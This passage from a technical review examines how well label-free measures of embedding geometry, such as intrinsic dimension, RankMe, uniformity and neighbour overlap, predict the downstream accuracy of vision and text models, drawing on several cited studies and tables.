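Something similar may happen in real training. As a DINO network improved, the intrinsic dimension of its embeddings fell while their RankMe rose. Mordacq and colleagues suggest that good networks compress their inputs onto a surface with few degrees of freedom and bend that surface through many directions.

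They also cite a theoretical reason for preferring low dimension. For a model that fits its N training examples perfectly, the error on new examples is bounded by a term proportional to N^(−1/k), where k is the dimension. With a million examples, this factor is 0.25 when k is 10 and 0.50 when k is 20. They acknowledge that this only bounds how fast the error shrinks, so models with similar dimensions can perform differently. The argument also assumes labelled examples of the classes in question.

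Low intrinsic dimension isn't good in itself. A network that maps every input to one point has dimension 0, and so does the hypothetical network with 100 collapsed bird species. Mordacq and colleagues found the measure less informative during the first ten passes of training, when the representations were still highly constrained.

However, intrinsic dimension provides information that L_uniform can't in the random-placement counterexample. Randomly placed embeddings fill all 127 dimensions of the sphere, so their estimated intrinsic dimension on unlabelled photographs should be suspiciously high. Intrinsic dimension could therefore complement a measure of spread, although these studies don't test the two together.

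In the survey of 260 models, intrinsic dimension correlated negatively with linear accuracy on all six datasets, from −0.18 on scenes to −0.76 on flowers, and correlations with nearest-neighbour accuracy were similar. But this ranking of measures also depends on the group of models. Among self-supervised models, Self-Cluster correlated more strongly with linear accuracy than intrinsic dimension did on each of the five datasets where both correlations were significant (−0.81 against −0.69 on CIFAR-100, for example). Among ResNets, the correlation for intrinsic dimension was significant on only two of the six datasets.

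### Choosing between versions of one model

A measure can also help choose settings for a single training method, which is similar to picking one of ten bird networks. Mordacq and colleagues trained versions of three methods with different learning rates, temperatures and other settings, then picked the version with the lowest intrinsic dimension or the highest RankMe. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are averages over birds, aircraft, scenes, CIFAR-10 and a large collection of species.

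| Method | ImageNet, worst to best | ImageNet, by intrinsic dimension | ImageNet, by RankMe | Other datasets, by intrinsic dimension | Other datasets, by RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 37.5–69.1 | 65.5 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 62.9 |
| DINO, small transformer | 48.4–69.1 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 62.4 | 63.8 |
| I-JEPA, base transformer | 49.0–66.5 | 66.4 | 61.9 | 60.0 | 59.5 |

Choosing by either RankMe or intrinsic dimension avoided the worst versions, and neither measure was clearly better. The VICReg network chosen by RankMe was the best on ImageNet, but it did worse on the other datasets than the one with the lowest intrinsic dimension. Even ImageNet labels would have been an imperfect guide, since choosing by ImageNet accuracy gave the same 62.9% as choosing by RankMe.

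The measures are much faster to compute than a linear probe. For a ResNet-50, computing intrinsic dimension took about 2 minutes, while a short linear probe took about 65. This speed makes them useful for discarding bad versions, but they seem too coarse to separate good versions that are two or three points apart.

### Text, image–text and dense tasks

Many text models now take a short instruction along with the text. According to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), the best degree of evenness may vary by task, and recent models seem to adjust how evenly they spread their embeddings to suit the task, so a single L_uniform value may not describe such a model. The ranking of models can also change with the task. Among the smaller Japanese models of Okada and colleagues, the encoder trained from scratch beat the pretrained decoder at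 retrieval (61.1 vs. 55.5) but lost on sentence similarity (80.6 vs. 83.4), so no single score per model could predict both results.

Text embeddings can also become less uniform as training progresses. The embeddings of *llm-jp-modernbert* did so between 4,000 and 100,000 pretraining steps, while positive pairs moved closer together.

The strongest correlations across public text models come from measures of local structure. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on paired texts, such as questions with their answers or sentences with their translations. For each pair, they listed each text's ten nearest neighbours and counted how many the two lists shared. When the models were given no instructions, the Spearman correlation between this overlap and the benchmark score was 0.89 to 0.97 for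 translation and 0.89 for one set of science questions. The correlation was mostly close to zero for pairs of contradictory sentences.

Computing the overlap requires the correct pairs, so it isn't a label-free predictor. Part of its correlation with search success also follows from its definition, because when a question and its answer have nearly the same embedding, they share neighbours and the search succeeds.

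*Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) examines another kind of collapse. Text models often average the embeddings of words or word fragments, and two different texts can have similar averages. Models with less of this collapse scored higher on a standard benchmark (Spearman correlation of −0.68 between collapse and score, p = 0.015). The p-value implies a sample of only about 12 models, and the collapse measure doesn't describe how texts spread over the sphere.

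Uniformity is a better predictor when the models share their training data. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) trains all 30 combinations of five image encoders and six text encoders on the same captioned images. A linear formula based on image uniformity and alignment, fitted to four of the image encoders, predicted how performance rose and then fell for the held-out fifth. The test was classification from class names. However, the fitted and held-out models use the same six text encoders, which makes the task easier than predicting the performance of an unrelated model. RankMe rose substantially with the size of the text encoder, so it could be misleading where larger text encoders hurt performance.

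Measures of spread are less reliable for dense tasks such as segmentation. Dai and colleagues combined effective rank with class separation in a single score, but on one dataset its Kendall correlation with performance still ranged from 0.00 for DINO to 0.90 for SwAV.

*Manekko* (2026) reports a similar failure for encoders of 3D medical scans. The encoder with by far the highest normalised effective rank, 0.83, did worse at segmentation than three others. This evidence is limited because each estimate used only ten scans per dataset, far too few to show how an encoder uses the hundreds of directions it may have.

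### How close these tests come to unseen classes

The surveys of vision models all use labelled training images from every target class, so none of them measures zero-shot retrieval. The nearest-neighbour test is closer to zero-shot retrieval than the linear classifier is.

Many target classes weren't new to the networks. Most of the 260 networks had trained on ImageNet at some stage, and others had trained on large web collections that probably include flowers, food and ordinary scenes. EuroSAT is probably the least familiar of the six datasets, and the measures were least reliable on it. Among self-supervised models, intrinsic dimension correlated with nearest-neighbour accuracy on EuroSAT in the wrong direction, at 0.52. Self-Cluster still had a correlation of −0.70, which is encouraging for spread as a predictor, but this result comes from a single dataset of satellite images.

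Model size could also explain the correlations, because larger models are often trained on more data and with better methods. When Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for parameter count, the correlation for intrinsic dimension weakened from −0.60 to −0.43 on CIFAR-100 and disappeared on scenes, but remained significant on the other five datasets.

In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) ran a small experiment with public architectures on classes that are more plausibly new. They fine-tuned six pretrained networks on 15 classes of CIFAR-100, then tested them on five kinds of flower that were not used in fine-tuning and are not classes in the standard ImageNet set. For each network, they used the layer that best separated the new classes.

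| Network | Accuracy, seen classes | Same-class share of neighbours, new classes | Linear probe, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 97% | 36% | 90% |
| Swin | 95% | 24% | 67% |
| PViT | 92% | 33% | 82% |
| CvT | 95% | 31% | 80% |
| PoolFormer | 93% | 33% | 83% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 30% | 80% |

The neighbour score is the share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to its class, counting as many neighbours as the class has images. Neighbours chosen at random would give about 20%. The score's Spearman correlation with accuracy on the seen classes is zero. The Swin network classified the seen classes as well as two of the other networks did, but it barely separated the unseen classes.

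Dyballa and colleagues tested six networks on five flower classes. The neighbour score and the linear probe ranked the networks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. If this held more widely, the linear-probe surveys would be better evidence about unseen classes than their design suggests. But the sample was small, and the study included no measure of how evenly the embeddings were spread.
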